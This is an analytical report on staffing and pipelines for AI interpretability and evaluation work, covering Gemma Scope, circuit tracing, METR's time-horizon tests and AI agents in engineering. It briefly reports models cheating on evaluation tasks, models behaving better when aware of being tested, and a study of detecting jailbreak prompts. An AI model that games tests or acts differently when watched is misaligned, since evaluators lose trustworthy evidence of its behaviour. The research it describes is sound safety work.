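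Ten people wrote the 2024 paper, and its statement of contributions shows that they specialized. Tom Lieberum led the work on fast training code and data loading, Senthooran Rajamanoharan designed JumpReLU and led the training, János Kramár wrote much of the underlying software, and Lewis Smith wrote the tutorial. Unlike most pipeline staff, several of them also helped invent the method.

The second release, in December 2025, covers all five sizes of Gemma 3, each in a base version and a chat version. Google DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes of data for it, five times as much as for the first release, and trained more than a trillion parameters. Keeping all that data at once would cost $2.2 million a month at $20 per terabyte, roughly a commercial cloud price.

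The release has 12 SAEs for each layer of each model, covering three locations, two sizes and two levels of sparsity. The largest model has about 60 layers, so it has more than 700 SAEs. For a few layers, the team also trained copies from different random starting points, so users can see which features depend on chance.

The release also contains transcoders, which are like SAEs but learn to imitate part of a layer's computation instead of rebuilding its activations. Researchers can use them to trace how features at one layer produce features at a later one. Cross-layer transcoders, the most ambitious kind, have weights linking each layer to every later layer, so a model with twice as many layers needs about four times as many weights. The team trained these only for the two smallest models.

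Six people wrote *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), and according to the paper, one of them, Callum McDougall, did "the bulk of this project". He could do so much because he adapted the earlier training code and tutorial, and because the team reused its own work. They fine-tuned the chat models' SAEs from the base models' SAEs, and built the multi-layer versions from finished single-layer ones.

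A feature atlas therefore needs far fewer people than a brain survey. The Allen Brain Observatory had more than 50, many of them handling live mice. Gemma Scope needed a few skilled engineers, very large computers and the support of a company that already ran them. Its six authors also relied on colleagues and outside partners who are not on the author list. But a pipeline that depends on one person for most of the work has the same weakness as a lab that depends on one postdoc. If that person left, someone would have to relearn the system for the next release.

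### Labels without an agreed quality check

Reading 30 million features at a minute each would take one person nearly 300 working years, so researchers use language models to label them. For Gemma Scope 2, the team showed a model some passages that activated a feature and some that did not, and asked it to explain the difference. They then gave a model the explanation and a shuffled set of passages, and asked which would activate the feature. A good explanation lets the model sort them correctly.

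Labelling features suits a pipeline because the same procedure has to run on every feature. Lin and Chanin (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders* that the prompt's wording, the data shown to the model and the model's settings all affect the label, and that labelling with a frontier model can be expensive. At a hypothetical one cent per label, the features of the first Gemma Scope would cost $300,000 to label. If two people used different prompts, an institute might have to pay that twice.

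Labelling can also hold up a release. Neuronpedia is a public website where researchers can browse features, run by a small organisation called Decode Research. When its *Gemma Scope 2* page went up, the SAEs were ready to download, but the site was still generating labels, which were expected to be finished in late January 2026, more than a month after the announcement.

The harder problem is deciding which labels and features are good enough to publish. The Allen Institute can reject a recording that fails a set threshold, but McDougall and colleagues write that there is no consensus on a reliable measure of an SAE's quality. Lieberum and colleagues had written the same a year earlier.

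It is easy to compute how many of an SAE's features are active at a time, and how much worse the language model predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the model's real activations. Neither measure shows whether the features match anything the model uses. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four designs on artificial data in which the true features were known. Three of the designs accounted for about 71% of the variation but found only 7% to 9% of the true features. Results on real models may differ, but a pipeline that used reconstruction as its quality check could pass a very poor atlas.

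Scores for labels have problems as well. The title of *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) states its finding. Transformers are the type of network behind most language models, and a random one has learned nothing. A quality check that scores trained and random transformers similarly cannot show that a feature reflects something the model has learned.

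Even the choice of average can change the result. Suppose 99 features score 0.9 and are each active on one token in 10,000, while one feature scores 0.1 and is active on one token in five. The plain average is 0.89. Weighting each feature by how often it is active lowers the average to 0.14, because the low-scoring feature accounts for nearly all the activity. DeepMind's researchers had noticed this problem in their earlier SAEs, and for Gemma Scope 2 they added a training penalty that removed every feature active on more than 10% of tokens. They had earlier warned that such a penalty might only split a bad feature into several rarer bad ones.

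Checking is therefore divided between staff, who can run the standard measurements on every SAE, and independent researchers, who need to ask whether those measurements mean anything. A small lab can do the latter with few resources once an atlas exists. For example, *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) tests whether labels still hold when text changes language, script or wording. The study used existing SAEs from Gemma Scope 2 for three sizes of model instead of training new ones.

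### Circuit tracing

Anthropic's work on circuit tracing combined a large engineering project with close study of single examples. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) wanted to describe the steps a model takes to reach an answer. They trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 10 million features on a small 18-layer model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku, then a commercial Anthropic model.

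They then replaced part of each layer with the transcoder. After they excluded easy test prompts, the small model's replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of the rest. That is too low to treat the replacement as the real model, so for any one prompt they added a correction at each layer that made the outputs match exactly, though the replacement may still work differently from the original.

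The result is a graph for each prompt showing how strongly each active feature affects later ones. One prompt gave the name of a fictional organisation, "The National Digital Analytics Group", followed by an opening bracket and the letter N. The model completed the acronym with "DAG". In the graph, three paths began at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", passed through features for the first letter of each word, and met at features that promoted "DAG".

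A full graph can have millions of links. Software removed about 90% of a graph's features while losing about 20% of the explained behaviour, but hundreds of features and tens of thousands of links often remained. A researcher had to find the important paths, group similar features and then test the explanation by altering a feature and checking whether the model's output changed as expected from the graph. It usually did. The method also leaves out how the model computes which earlier words to attend to.

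Training the transcoder is pipeline work, because it costs a lot at the start and researchers can then use it for many prompts. Choosing a prompt and interpreting its graph is closer to a postdoc's work. Anthropic had people for both kinds of work in one group. The paper has 27 authors, eight of them core contributors.

Other organisations could then share the work. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit-tracing tools*, Decode Research built the public interface on Neuronpedia, and the graphs for Gemma used transcoders from DeepMind's Gemma Scope project. Gemma Scope's 2024 release had included those transcoders as a small extra, for a single model. Like the Allen Brain Observatory's hippocampus recordings, they proved useful for something their makers had not specifically planned.

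Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe how researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind later reproduced and extended the method together. McDougall, who led Gemma Scope 2, also co-wrote the circuit-tracing paper with 26 others. DeepMind adopted part of the method in its atlas within nine months.

### Serving models and tools

A small lab may have a good idea for an experiment on a large model but lack the hardware to run it. A model with 400 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 800 gigabytes, so the lab would need ten chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to load it. The chips would then be idle while the researchers analysed their results.

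The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a shared alternative. It plans to host the largest open models on a national computing system and let researchers examine and alter their internal workings, according to the award summary on HigherGov, a website that lists government grants. Ordinary chatbot services return only text, so they are of little use for studying activations. Northeastern University leads the project with a $9 million NSF award, according to NCSA's *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI*. NCSA, the supercomputing center at the University of Illinois, supplies the machines.

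The award is less than half of what the Allen Brain Observatory probably cost in one year. The full cost is higher, because the NSF pays for the computers separately, but sharing a model is still much cheaper than buying a cluster for every lab. NDIF is also working with a network of 63 universities and colleges to find and support users, which few labs would do for their own software.

NDIF works like a core facility for AI models. It can outlast any particular method because researchers need access to a running model's activations whether they are testing an SAE or a later method that replaces it.

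Neuronpedia has had to adapt to new methods in this way. In July 2026, researchers introduced the Jacobian lens, a method for finding the concepts a model is using before it answers. Within days of the launch, Neuronpedia had added it for ten more models. It also runs an API for natural language autoencoders, another new method. By default, each user can request 120 explanations an hour, each covering up to 16 tokens, so that a few heavy users can't take all the capacity.

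Somebody has to answer users' questions, set such limits and fix the site when it breaks. None of this would help a postdoc become a PI. A staff engineer who does it well makes every lab's method easier to test, including competing methods.

### Do methods change too fast?

The main objection to industrialising interpretability is that a team may spend a year building a pipeline for a method that researchers have stopped trusting. This nearly happened with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, the DeepMind group behind Gemma Scope, reported disappointing results on a practical task and made basic SAE research a lower priority.

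They tried to detect whether a user wanted help with something harmful. The training set had 4,046 prompts, some of which used jailbreaks, tricks meant to get past a model's safeguards. They used a separate set of 3,850 prompts, with different data and different jailbreaks, to test whether a detector would work on jailbreaks it had not seen.

They compared SAEs with linear probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's activations with labelled examples. The probes were almost perfect on both sets. A detector based on a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. One based on about 20 features fitted it but did noticeably worse on the new jailbreaks. Extra SAE training on chat data closed only about half the gap. Probes trained on the SAE's reconstructions also did worse than probes on the original activations, which suggests that the SAE had lost useful information.

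The SAEs did help in one way, by revealing that harmful and harmless prompts in the training data differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. The team could then correct this before comparing the methods. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods could also detect poor data and match SAEs on other classification tasks.

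Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the DeepMind experiment was a poor test of SAEs. Even if an SAE separated a model's concepts perfectly, he argued, a detector built from a few of those concepts might not handle new jailbreaks better than an ordinary probe. He thought the result was better evidence about the limits of interpretability in general than about SAEs. Neel Nanda, one of the DeepMind group, answered that the group had changed its mind because of many results, including failures on other tasks and known flaws in SAEs. He thought it would be easier to find uses for SAEs if they were as good as people had hoped.

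Both agreed that SAEs could help researchers discover things and form hypotheses. In 2026 Peng, Movva and colleagues argued more generally, in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, that SAEs are especially good at finding concepts you did not know to look for, but may be the wrong tool if you already know the concept you want. This explains why SAEs lost to probes, which need labelled examples of a known concept. An auditor who has no idea what might be wrong with a model cannot train a probe for it. The argument also makes an atlas more like the Allen Institute's surveys, which are useful mainly to people who bring their own questions.

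DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 nine months after reporting disappointing results with SAEs. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says that the team still hoped the tools would be useful to others. Smith and colleagues had been free to criticise their own work. A staff team that existed only to produce SAEs would have found it harder to report that the field had probably invested too much in them, because its members might have lost their jobs. An institute could reduce this risk by promising pipeline staff that they will work on the next method.

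Methods have continued to change in 2026. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to turn activations into sentences and a second to turn the sentences back into activations. A good description lets the second model recover the original activations. The descriptions are much easier to read than a list of features, but they can be wrong. Subhash Kantamneni had also been first author of the paper that questioned SAEs, and so helped both to test the old method and to develop an alternative.

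Other researchers question whether transcoders are worth training. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (October 2026) reports that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise". Ameisen and colleagues had already said that ordinary neurons could yield useful graphs and that somebody would probably find a better method than theirs. In November, Neuronpedia published 8.6 million neurons from nine models. Neurons are already part of the model, so obtaining them requires no extra training.

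New methods do not always make old ones useless. Lin and Chanin found that a natural language autoencoder could sometimes label SAE features, although they did not know why. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) shows that researchers were still improving transcoder training in November 2026, more than two years after SAEs came into wide use.

Models also go out of date, unlike the mouse brain, which a 2006 map still describes. By May 2026, less than six months after the release of Gemma Scope 2, Neuronpedia (2026) was hosting SAEs for Gemma 4, made by Decode Research rather than Google. Many other new SAEs on the site cover only one middle layer of a model. A small group can manage that, but SAEs for a single layer cannot show how a computation develops from layer to layer.

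An atlas of an older model is still useful for testing methods, but much less useful for judging whether the newest model is safe. Biologists study fruit flies partly because so many tools for them already exist, and interpretability researchers have kept using Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 for the same reason.

### How long a method must last

A simple calculation shows when a pipeline is worth building. Suppose that it costs F to set up, and that each item then costs p. A small lab has no set-up cost but spends l on each item. An item might be one layer of one model. After n items the lab has spent n × l and the pipeline has spent F + n × p, so the two have cost the same when

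n = F / (l − p)

Suppose, with invented figures, that a pipeline costs $2 million to set up, and that each item then costs $2,000 to process, compared with $10,000 in the lab. The pipeline breaks even at 2,000,000 / 8,000 = 250 items, which takes 12.5 months at 20 items a month. If researchers abandon the method after nine months, the pipeline will have processed 180 items for $2.36 million, which the lab could have done for $1.8 million.

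Pace matters as much as price. The ten Gemma 3 models have about 375 layers, so a team with good reason to cover them all at once would pass 250 items in a single release, even if the method was out of date a few months later. If only 20 layers interested anybody, a small lab would be much cheaper.

The formula fails if the pipeline's cost per item is no lower than the lab's, because the pipeline can never recover its set-up cost. It is also little use if the lab could not do the work at any realistic price. No ordinary lab could store 110 petabytes, so only a large organisation could have built a complete atlas of Gemma 3. AI agents could also change the answer if they cut the lab's costs more than the pipeline's.

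Set-up costs vary widely between methods. Neuronpedia added the Jacobian lens for ten models within days, so it was evidently cheap to scale. If set-up cost only $50,000 and the other figures stayed the same, a pipeline would pay for itself at the seventh item. An expensive method needs to last much longer, and a funder should want more evidence that it works before paying to scale it.

A team can also reuse much of what it builds. McDougall reused code, training methods and a tutorial from the first Gemma Scope, and data servers and websites can serve several methods. Suppose $1.5 million of the $2 million goes on things the next method can use. Switching then costs only $500,000, which the team recovers after 63 items, or just over three months at 20 a month. The first method's results would still have to justify most of the spending, unless the funder counted the shared tools as an investment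 in later methods.

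## Which parts of AI evaluation suit a pipeline, and which a small lab?

Evaluation, the structured testing of what an AI model can do or tends to do, involves more routine work than interpretability, and testers have to repeat much of it for every new model. But somebody has to think of a good test first, and nobody has found a way to make that routine.

METR, a non-profit, describes its methods in enough detail for readers to follow one evaluation from start to finish. Its best-known measure is the time horizon, which rates a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, based on how long they take a skilled person.

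| Step | What staff repeat for each model | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding what to measure | Nothing | Nearly all of it |
| Writing tasks | Nothing, until models find the tasks too easy | Ideas for tasks, and whether each is fair |
| Timing skilled people | Nothing, once a task has a time | Estimates for tasks too long to time |
| Getting the model's best performance | Connecting the model, trial runs | Choosing its tools and budget |
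| Running the tasks | All of it | Very little |
| Checking for errors and cheating | Automatic searches of every run | Rulings on suspicious runs |
| Reporting | Standard measures and graphs | What the results mean for safety |

### Deciding what to measure

Most AI tests produce a percentage score, which tells an outsider little about what a model could do at work. METR's researchers plotted success against human working time instead. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, they fit a curve to each model's successes and failures. One way to write the curve is

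p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here t is the time a task takes a person, p(t) is the model's predicted chance of success, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The variable h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model should succeed half the time. If h is two hours and k is 1, the model should succeed on 80% of 30-minute tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

One person with a good idea can do this step or criticise it. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the statistician William Fithian re-analysed METR's results for 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. A model whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to five hours, though both horizons grew tenfold.

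AI models are not yet good at this step either. METR's latest capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included a task in which models designed new evaluations. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, though they rated the newest models "borderline above the bar".

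### Writing tasks and timing people

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task must make sense to someone who has never seen the project, and a program must be able to score it. METR once advertised for a manager to lead engineers in writing tasks to one format, the METR Task Standard. A shared format lets staff run hundreds of tasks by different authors on the same system.

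In January 2026 METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, adding 73, removing 15 and updating 53 (METR, 2026). It therefore dropped or changed 40% of the original tasks, which it had been using to publish results for ten months. Some tasks had confusing instructions or faulty scoring, and some were easy to pass by cheating. Permanent staff are well placed to find such faults because they watch one model after another attempt the same task, whereas a postdoc who wrote the task for a paper would probably have moved on.

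To time the tasks, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. If one person finishes in two hours and another in eight, the task counts as four hours long. Recruiting these people and checking their work is itself a pipeline, and an older list of METR vacancies included a "human data lead" and an engineer for the "human data pipeline".

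Timing people becomes impractical for long tasks, which now matter most. METR had measured times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the others. In a separate study, METR paid software developers $150 an hour, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). At that rate, three attempts at one 40-hour task would cost $18,000, and three attempts at each of 30 such tasks would cost $540,000.

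*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the independent analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), tested how much the uncertainty in human task times affects METR's results. Counting people's failed attempts raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%, but the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR's method is therefore much better at showing how fast models improve than at measuring the horizon of any one model.

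### Running a new model

METR's staff first connect the model to a scaffold, software that gives it tools and manages its steps. They then try it on a small development set of tasks and fix failures unrelated to its ability. This takes experience, because a poor score can come from either a weak model or a badly connected one.

They then run every task six times, for about 1,000 runs in all. The runs should take a day, but the whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks because equipment breaks and some tasks need repair. METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*, a job advert offering up to $503,000, describes the people who do this work. They run the models, check the results, improve the software, write up the findings and keep several evaluations on schedule at once.

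The computing budget for each run also affects the score. The UK AI Security Institute is a government body with more than 100 technical staff and early access to leading models. In 2026 it reported that raising the usual cap on computing changed both the measured ability of AI agents and the apparent speed of progress. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) quotes the institute's warning that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". If a pipeline gives every model the same small budget, its results are comparable but may understate what an attacker with more money could do.

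When the runs finish, METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag possible cheating, and several people review the flagged runs before anyone changes a score. Other problems have no standard check yet. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) notes that models are often aware of being tested and behave better as a result. METR's researchers are exploring very realistic simulations and ways to detect a model's thoughts about being tested, but they are unsure whether the simulations are feasible. This work resembles what a small lab does more than what a pipeline does.

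A pipeline can also apply the same mistake to every model. In March 2026 METR corrected an error in its statistical analysis that had affected its measurements. Outside analysts can look for such errors because METR publishes its analysis code and the results of individual runs.

### Inspect as shared equipment

AISI's open-source tool, Inspect, does for evaluation some of what Harp does for the Allen Institute's instruments. A test written in Inspect has a dataset of tasks, a solver that lets the model work on them, and a scorer that marks the results. A tester can keep all three and change only the model. Small groups can use Inspect instead of writing their own software, and AISI can run tests that other people wrote.

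METR built its own system, Vivaria, in 2023, but moved to Inspect for the 2026 suite. To check the effect of the change, it ran five models on the same tasks in both systems. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 122 minutes on Vivaria and 164 on Inspect, while GPT-4o's was 9.2 minutes on Vivaria and 6.0 on Inspect. These estimates are noisy, but GPT-4o and o3, both from OpenAI, scored significantly higher on Vivaria. METR attributed only a small share of the changes in its estimates to the new system. A set-up adapted to one model gives better evidence of what that model can do, but a standard one is better for comparing models.

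The new tasks mattered more. Time horizons had doubled every 165 days since 2023 when measured with the old suite, and every 131 days with the new one. METR re-measured only 14 of the 33 models it had tested earlier, partly because some were no longer publicly available. The Allen Institute can reprocess a recording from 2016, but outsiders can't retest a model once a company withdraws it.

Shared software still needs staff. METR (2026) sought an engineer with at least eight years' experience of cloud systems to maintain Inspect and Hawk, METR's addition to Inspect. These tools run many thousands of isolated test environments at once. Built In London's *AI Security Institute* lists AISI posts that need very different people. One is for someone to add features to Inspect and host open models, and another is for a leader who can turn vague questions about chemical and biological risks into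 workable projects.

### Reporting before release

Companies usually give outsiders little time to test an unreleased model. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 and used five tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly and a set of philosophical arguments to score. METR's standard evaluation takes about ten business days, so a group that began writing its tasks when access opened would have had almost nothing to report.

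For Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) also used a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic researcher. It finished its observations on 23 September and published them on 9 November, when the model came out. It judged the model a large step up on tasks with checkable answers but, based on more than a benchmark score, thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

The tester's independence also has limits. METR did both evaluations without pay and drafted the summaries, but Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved the final version. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its staff saw much more internal information, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the staff found most informative. METR had secured the right to say that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended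 on the redacted material. A standing organisation can negotiate such terms more easily than a small lab where a postdoc wants to publish one paper.

### Why a test ages faster than an atlas

The mouse brain stays the same from year to year, but AI developers try to make each model better than the last. Once every model gets full marks on a test, the test can no longer be used to compare them.

ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles that people find easy, has gone through three versions since François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, introduced it in 2019. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), most AI systems scored below 20% on the first version for five years, but the winner of a competition in 2024 reached 55.5%. *ARC-AGI-2*, by Chollet and colleagues, reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on the second version in May 2025. The winner of that year's competition reached 24%.

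The third version, ARC-AGI-3, replaced still puzzles with small games that have no instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal themselves. The score depends on how many actions a model takes to finish each level compared with people, so a model that finishes by trial and error scores low (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). When the test launched in March 2026, people could solve every game and frontier models scored under 1%.

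A replacement test takes time to build. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the series, released a preview of the games in July 2025 and took about eight months to turn them into a full test. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes building hundreds of new games.

METR's suite has aged similarly. METR needs tasks a model fails as well as tasks it passes to place the model on the curve. Claude Opus 4.6 solved so many of the hardest tasks that METR could say only that the model's horizon was probably between 5 and 66 hours, Understanding AI reports. By May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

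A simple formula estimates how long a suite will last. If it can measure horizons up to C, the best model's horizon is h, and horizons double every d months, the suite lasts

L = d × log₂(C / h)

The best model in the January 2026 results had a horizon of 320 minutes. The length of task that frontier models can complete now doubles about every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). At that rate, the horizon would reach the 16-hour ceiling in 5.7 months. METR posted its warning after a little over three months because the next models improved faster than that rate.

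Faisal also reports that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If progress continues at the same rate, a new suite would need to measure horizons about 100 times as long, or roughly 4,000 hours, to last two years. A person would need more than two years to finish one such task, so the suite would be out of date before anyone could time it.

Testers will probably have to replace their tasks often or measure something other than their length. Under the break-even rule for interpretability pipelines, a suite of tasks that lasts only six months has few models to spread its cost over. The software that runs the suite, the contractors who time it and the staff who check it can all serve the next one, so a funder should expect to replace the tasks and reuse the rest.

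### One try or many

Repeated runs can keep an easy test useful for longer. A model that scores 97% might make its mistakes at random or fail the same 3% of questions every time, and one run isn't enough to tell which. If its mistakes are random, with a 97% chance of getting any question right on each try, it would answer only about 86% of questions correctly five times in a row. If it always fails the same 3%, it would still answer 97% correctly all five times.

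Whether a model's best result over many tries (its ceiling) or its worst (its floor) matters depends on the risk. If a model can design a dangerous attack once in 50 tries, the ceiling matters because a criminal may need only that one success. The floor matters for a model that a hospital relies on all day.

GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. In METR's repeated runs on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) used the public records of such runs to study how an agent's risk of failure changes during a task, and argues that this cannot be determined from the time-horizon curve alone.

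Repeated testing suits a pipeline better than almost any other step. Testing 20 models five times on three versions of each of 500 questions would produce 150,000 answers to score in the same way. A postdoc would find the work tedious, and a small change in the wording or settings halfway through would spoil the comparison.

### Do standing teams measure only what they already measure?

Critics argue that standing teams keep running the tests they already have. There are good reasons to do so, since a trend line needs the same measurement every year, staff know the existing system, and outsiders expect the next point on the graph. But the tests may suit the team's system better than the question being studied. METR, for example, needs tasks that a program can score, and these are not typical of real work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports that METR rates each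 task on 16 kinds of "messiness", and that the average is 3.2, with none above 8.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons with AI companies' records of their own work. Estimates of METR's horizons based on other benchmark scores are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure at 80% success, and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios mean little, because METR did not measure these horizons itself and the kinds of work differ. But the gap is large enough to suggest that a precise trend on tidy tasks can mislead people about messier work.

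METR's record does not fully fit the criticism. METR says in its advert for evaluation staff that they do not simply repeat the same evaluation. It has also begun to measure how models tend to behave and how easily people can monitor them. *Member of Technical Staff*, its notice for researchers, lists capability measurement, the work that made METR famous, as "currently paused". The November update, by eleven contributors, added much longer tasks and others that call for judgement, such as scoring philosophical arguments.

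METR was still slow to replace a measure it knew was failing. It reported in February that the enlarged suite was "nearly saturated", and released the update about nine months later. Meanwhile, it was also testing unreleased models and assessing risks across the industry. An institute that wants new tests should probably keep some staff free of work tied to model releases, as Arc meant to protect its tool developers from the labs' requests.

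Funders can also steer a standing team. AISI narrowed its focus in 2025 and changed its name from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute. Its director welcomed the clearer remit in *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025). But if every evaluator depended on one government, a topic outside that remit might go untested.

Small independent groups can add tests that nobody has asked for. Chollet started ARC-AGI alone, and several of METR's most useful critics also worked alone. But they rely on standing teams, because few could pay for thousands of runs or get a company to share an unreleased model. Fithian needed METR's data to show what was wrong with the curve.

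### Outside authors, central staff

Funders can combine the two by paying outsiders to invent tests and a central team to run them. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI did the first part on a large scale with Humanity's Last Exam. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) notes that models already scored above 90% on popular tests, so the organisers wanted a harder one. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed to the exam's 2,500 questions, according to the University of Sydney (2026), and the organisers rejected any submission that leading models could answer.

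That filter keeps a test hard, but it also makes the first scores understate the models' ability. A model that gets a question right half the time may fail it during the check, so the question stays in. On the next run the same model would score higher without having improved. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* reports that Google's Gemini 3 reached 48.4%, and some of the rise since the exam's release may have had this cause. A central team could reduce the problem by trying each question several times before deciding whether to keep it.

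METR has offered bounties for tasks and runs other people's evaluations as well as its own. Inspect makes this easier, because a group of three can write a test on its own computers and send it to an institute that has access to unreleased models, without needing access itself. This resembles OpenScope, in which outside scientists propose experiments and the Allen Institute's staff run them.

A programme like this for AI would need to review proposals quickly, since after a year's wait a proposed test might measure something every model could already do. It would also need people who did not build the existing tests to help choose new ones, or it would tend to fund similar tests. Like OpenScope, it could hide applicants' names from reviewers.

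The central team would still have to check every task it bought and keep it secret, because a company that saw the tasks could train a model to pass them. Outside authors know the answers to their own tasks and may later work for an AI company, so the team should ask for more tasks than it needs and wait until a model arrives for testing to choose which ones to use.

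## Do AI agents reduce the need for staff engineers?

A standing evaluation team spends much of its time writing, running and repairing software. AI agents, which are models that carry out computer tasks with little supervision, can now do much of this work. An institute about to hire ten engineers on long contracts might reasonably wonder whether it will still need them in three years.

AI agents reduce the need for staff engineers if they speed up engineering more than they speed up the work of directing research. Suppose a research leader can direct 10 experiments a month, which means choosing them, reading the results and deciding what to try next. If an engineer can build and check two experiments a month, the leader needs five engineers. If agents triple each engineer's output, the leader needs fewer than two. But if agents also let the leader direct 30 experiments a month, the leader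 still needs five engineers, and the group runs three times as many experiments.

### When a model chooses the experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested the leader's role on eight AI research tasks, such as choosing training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. A "researcher" described each experiment in words, and a coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code, ran it and reported back. The researcher then chose the next experiment without ever seeing the code. The researcher was either one of 20 AI models or one of 24 human experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Every researcher had 40 hours of computing on a single AI chip.

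The measure was how much computing the researcher, human or AI, needed to reach a given score. Claude Opus 5.5, the best model, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt at each task, so it could match a 40-hour result in about 17 hours. The 95% interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because there were few tasks and results varied greatly between them. A run cost $282 on average with the model and $9,123 with an expert, including the expert's pay.

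Neither side of this comparison included an engineer. The agent wrote all the code for the human experts' experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn also let one Opus 4.8 agent do both the experts' work and the coding, and it performed about as well as the pair at roughly half the cost. This suggests that a small lab may not need an engineer for projects that fit on one chip. However, none of these tasks resembled storing 110 petabytes of activations for a feature atlas.

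The result should worry postdocs more than PIs, because the researcher had to find the best answer to a problem fixed in advance, which is the part of a project that a PI usually hands to a postdoc. Jaffe and Sherburn did not test whether models can pick problems worth solving. They did check for originality, and found no component new to the literature in either the 540 model submissions they classified or the experts' submissions, so the tasks may have left little room for invention.

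The models also had a clear score to improve, which is rare in research. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tried fell by half or more, though four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop. Models were worse than people at telling a real improvement from luck. In the best human runs, people first measured how much the results varied between repeats and later ignored any gain smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another strong model, rarely repeated an experiment.

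Some of these weaknesses may not last. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. Their final scores relative to the experts have doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, so efficiency is now improving much faster than the quality of the final answers.

Choosing the problem is harder for AI agents. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better and compared their answers with the preferences of experienced researchers. Across 92 pairs, researchers agreed with one another an estimated 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed with them 60% of the time, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. Experts can all be wrong about a proposal, so the test measures agreement rather than good judgement, but it is the closest anyone has come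 to testing a PI's main role.

### A company that doubled its output

Most of the evidence on engineers comes from software companies. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer told staff to double their output within a year using AI, and the firm did not limit their spending on AI tools. Output was measured by the number of code changes each developer submitted.

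The average number of changes per developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Some of that increase would have happened without AI. By comparing each developer with colleagues in the same month, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the number of changes by about 1.5. The changes also got larger, and more of them were new features and bug fixes, so developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces.

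The firm must have had about 50% more people submitting code, because total changes rose 3.1-fold while changes per developer rose 2.1-fold. Some of the additional people were probably managers, whose output rose by 86% when they started using AI, the largest gain of any group. A PI who gave up programming years ago might also return to it with AI, which would bring her closer to the working group leader that Janelia's founders had in mind.

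The number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so the extra code doubled the load on each one. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. For every 100 changes in early 2025, there were 310 a year later. People reviewed about 211 of these, up from 89, and skipped about 99, up from 11. Their reviews also became thinner, with the share of changes on which a reviewer wrote a comment falling from 39% to 21%.

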